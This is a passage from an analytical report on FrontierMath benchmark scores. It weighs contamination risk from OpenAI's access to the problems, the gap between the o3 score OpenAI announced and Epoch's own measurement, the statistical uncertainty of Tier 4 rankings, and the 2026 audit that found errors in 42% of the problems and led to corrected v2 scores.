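In the same analysis, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. OpenAI ran the 16 attempts itself, and Epoch AI graded them. Epoch attributes the extra successes to web search, saying that no other model in the comparison had it. But in its report on Deep Think, a Google model in the comparison, Epoch says that model could search the web too. Web search may still explain the result, since Deep Think had only one attempt per problem. Epoch did not say how many of the 14 were held-out problems, so contamination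 remains possible.

Changing a problem is a more direct way to catch memorisation, because a remembered answer will then usually be wrong. Epoch AI did this with only one problem, a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved. Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Epoch did not say whether OpenAI had the original. Repeating the exercise on all 28 shared problems would be a much better test than comparing their success rate with that of 20 different ones.

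Models can also get help from published work, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's access. On one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to succeed, apparently because it used a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that using the literature ranges from reproducing a known solution to combining known results in a way that is legitimate research. Their benchmark has 68 open problems, so no funder could have had an answer key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it, and the other four systems scored zero.

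### The gap between OpenAI's o3 score and Epoch's

OpenAI's claims about o3 have attracted more suspicion than any of these comparisons. In December 2024 the company said o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch tested the released model and got about 10%, in results that *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates to 18 April 2025.

Epoch AI says OpenAI's score may have differed from its own because OpenAI used a better scaffold, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's score came from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290 private problems in the later version.

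The change in problems cannot easily explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even on the extreme assumption that all 29 were among the earlier 180 and that o3 could also solve all ten public samples, its score would be 39 of 180, or just under 22%, which is still below OpenAI's figure.

Extra computation is a more convincing explanation. Epoch's Elliot Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. He had also seen that the reasoning behind o3-mini's higher score was extremely long, with the model often catching its mistakes and going back to try something else. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%, while OpenAI had reported 32%.

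The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and everyday usefulness.

The released o3 also did significantly worse than the December version on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit. A drop on both benchmarks suggests a weaker model or less computation rather than a cause specific to FrontierMath.

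The low score in April counts against the theory that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The released model failed about 90% of the 290 problems, even though OpenAI had solutions to most of them. But Epoch's test could not confirm the 25% claim either, because it used a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December, so the December score still rests on OpenAI's own test. The Tier 4 records of October and November 2025 do not have this weakness, because Epoch ran those tests.

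## How accurate the Tier 4 scores were

The two record scores could also be misleading for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's funding. The most serious is that more than a third of the Tier 4 problems had errors, which Epoch found only in 2026.

### Forty-eight problems make a small test

A score on 48 problems is an estimate of how a model would do on problems of this kind in general, and a different 48 would have given a somewhat different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of 48, which gives

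√(0.1875 × 0.8125 / 48) ≈ 0.056

or about 6 percentage points, the same margin that Epoch AI prints beside the score. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 32%. For GPT-5 Pro's six problems it runs from about 6% to 25%, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

Overlapping ranges don't quite rule out a real difference between the models, because both faced the same problems. A fairer comparison counts only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. The best case for Gemini 3 Pro is that it solved all six problems that GPT-5 Pro solved, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to go to either model, and all three would go to the same model one time in four. If the models had fewer solved problems in common, chance would produce a lead this large even more often.

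A model's results also vary between attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two Epoch AI runs, but two of the six were different the second time. If we treat these as repeats of one test, although their set-ups differed, the model's total would typically vary by about 1.4 problems from run to run. A three-problem lead is therefore unreliable, even as a comparison on these 48 problems alone.

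The results on Tiers 1–3, which have 290 scored problems, are firmer evidence of Google's progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% there, give or take 3 points, while the best single run Epoch AI had seen by mid-October scored 29%. A nine-point rise on that many problems is hard to attribute to luck, although it doesn't show how GPT-5 Pro would have compared.

### Changes to the test and the marking

Epoch increased the token budget tenfold between the two records. An experiment on Tiers 1–3 gives some idea of how much this mattered. Under the old limit, GPT-5 scored 25% and ran out of tokens on 3% of the problems, according to Epoch AI. With ten times the budget, it never ran out and scored 29%. The unfinished problems can account for only about three of the four points gained, so some of the gain was probably luck, unless the tighter limit also led the model to shorten its reasoning on other problems.

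Epoch's token limit may also have lowered GPT-5 Pro's score when Epoch tested it through the API in October, but probably not by much. The model solved six problems in that test and six in the ChatGPT app, where the limit did not apply.

Gemini 3 Pro's score may have been too low for a different reason. Calls to Google's API kept failing, and Epoch AI marked a problem wrong if at least ten retries had failed too. This happened with three of the 48 problems. The model solved 9 of the 45 problems it could finish, so it would have solved between 9 and 12 (19% to 25%) if the API had worked. Given its success rate, it would most likely have solved one more problem or none.

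Epoch was harsher on xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. When a call to the model failed, Epoch marked the problem without retrying. This happened on 8 of the 48 problems, so Grok 4's score of 2% is a poor guide to how it compared with the other models.

In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch re-marked the models' existing answers, which raised GPT-5 Pro's score from 6 problems to 7 (15%). The other had a mistake in its statement, which Epoch corrected before rerunning the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed at 9 after both corrections.

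With the lead down to two problems, the ranking is even less certain than it looked in November. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved all three problems lost to API errors, and had also solved everything that GPT-5 Pro did, it would lead by 12 to 7. Two equally good models would still produce a split that lopsided about one time in sixteen.

### Right answers by unintended routes

When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, and had done so by relying on true assumptions that they had not properly justified, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were the first to solve the two problems by Jay Pantone that models solved with numerical shortcuts, so shortcuts were already earning points around the time of the two records. On another problem, GPT-5.4 Pro later used a 2011 preprint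 that the problem's author had overlooked.

These answers were correct, and Epoch was right to count them. But because only the final answer is marked, a model that relies on an unproved assumption gets full credit if the assumption happens to be true and none if it is false. One problem's author told Epoch AI he thought models were failing it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, and so missed a subtler truth. He had needed to attempt that proof in his own research. A Tier 4 score is therefore a fair measure of how often a model can find the answer, but it overstates how often the model could write an acceptable proof.

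Shortcuts do not fully account for the later scores, though. The last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved was also one of Pantone's. When GPT-6 Astra solved it in September 2026, he said the solution was close to his own, 量子位 reports.

### The 2026 audit

Errors in the problems lowered scores more than shortcuts raised them. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty marking script. In October 2025, the month of GPT-5 Pro's record, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but used 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate.

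The true error rate was about four times the earlier estimate. According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an independent audit. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

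By the time it published v2 on 12 June, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, a total of 38%. That left 43 problems, of which 41 count towards the score.

OpenAI appears to have paid for at least part of this work. Epoch AI lists the company as a 2026 client for a data audit whose name and date match those of the review behind v2.

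A company that pays to correct a test of its own models has an interest in the result. If OpenAI reported problems because its models' answers disagreed with the answer key, the audit would have been most likely to catch errors that lowered OpenAI's scores. Having a rival's model also screen the problems, and mathematicians make the decisions, reduces this risk. The remaining risk applies to every developer, because AI reviewers are good at catching a key that contradicts a model's correct answer but may miss one that agrees with a model's mistake. Any errors left in v2 are therefore more likely to raise models' scores than the errors in v1 were.

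### How a wrong answer key lowers scores

An error in a problem can lower a model's score by making a correct answer count as wrong. The statement of one of the ten public problems in Tiers 1–3 contained a mistake, so the question as written had a different answer from the one in Epoch AI's key. Several models answered the question as written and got 281718171540, which the marking script counted as wrong. Epoch AI confirmed in January 2026 that this answer was correct for that wording.

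If a fraction e of the problems have faults like this, a model that solves a fraction s of sound problems will score about s(1 − e). The audit faulted up to 19 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, so e may have been as high as about 0.4, and even a model that could solve every sound problem might have scored only 60%. An error can also raise a score, but only if the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, which is unlikely when the answer is a long exact number.

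The audit also weakens Epoch's October 2025 estimate that about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound but likely too hard for then-current models. The estimate assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, but 43% did. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed to solve in a hundred extra attempts each may have been impossible to get right because of such errors.

### Correcting the two records

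Epoch's announcement of v2 gave no corrected scores for GPT-5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro, but they can be roughly estimated. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 that counted, and neither model got credit for any of them, then Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of the 29 sound problems (31%) and GPT-5 Pro, after the January regrading, solved 7 (24%). These figures are closer to upper limits, because some of the models' correct answers may have been on problems that Epoch later changed. Even so, both record scores probably understated what the models could do, perhaps by as much as ten percentage points.

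The order of the two models is harder to correct. Epoch AI reports that model rankings on v2 are similar to those on v1, which suggests that the errors affected most models' scores about equally. This is some evidence that large differences between models are real, but little evidence about the order of two models separated by two problems, because either could have had correct answers marked wrong on any of the twelve problems that Epoch corrected.

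### Whether corrections explain the jump in scores

Scores rose sharply with v2, but models were also improving quickly at the time. Comparing the same model's scores on both versions helps to separate the effect of the new version from that of better models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to about 76%.

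Google's system solved 23 problems on v1 and 31 of the 41 problems (76%) on v2. If Epoch removed none of the original 23, the system needed to solve eight more, and those could easily have come from the twelve corrected problems.

GPT-5.5 solved 17 problems on v1, and its v2 score corresponds to 29 of 40, with one problem apparently left unscored. Removing faulty problems raises the percentage but cannot add correct answers. The twelve corrected problems could account for the whole increase only if the model failed all the faulty problems on v1, solved every corrected one on v2, and repeated all its earlier successes. A model that solves about three-quarters of the problems would be expected to solve nine of the twelve, which would bring its total to 26, or 65%.

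So corrections can explain most of GPT-5.5's jump, and in principle all of it. The remaining three problems are within the expected variation between runs. A change in the scaffold is a less likely cause, because Epoch's published prompts give the same tools and token limits for both versions.

GPT-5.5's score jumped when Epoch corrected its solutions to the problems, which is also some evidence against contamination. A model that had memorised the original solutions would have reproduced their errors and lost points after the correction. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI never had the solutions to the held-out problems and Epoch has not said how many of the corrected problems were held out.

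### Scores since the correction

When v2 came out, Claude Fable 5 had the top Tier 4 score, 88% (36 of the 41 problems), according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, 量子位 was listing it at 90.2%, one problem more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83%. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, or all but one problem, in its announcement of the model.

Across all models and attempts, AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated. These solutions are the best evidence that few wrong answers remain in v2, because a model that works a problem correctly will not match a wrong answer key, and a model that makes a mistake in a long calculation will rarely reach the same wrong answer as the key. Epoch's page for v2 listed no further corrections as of 17 November 2026.

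Epoch has moved to unsolved problems for harder tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page dates the first such benchmark to January 2026, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another in September. The Erdős test requires a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors. However, AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch is still seeking expert review of those 18. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two problems within the limit of $300 each. It solved five when Epoch allowed larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.
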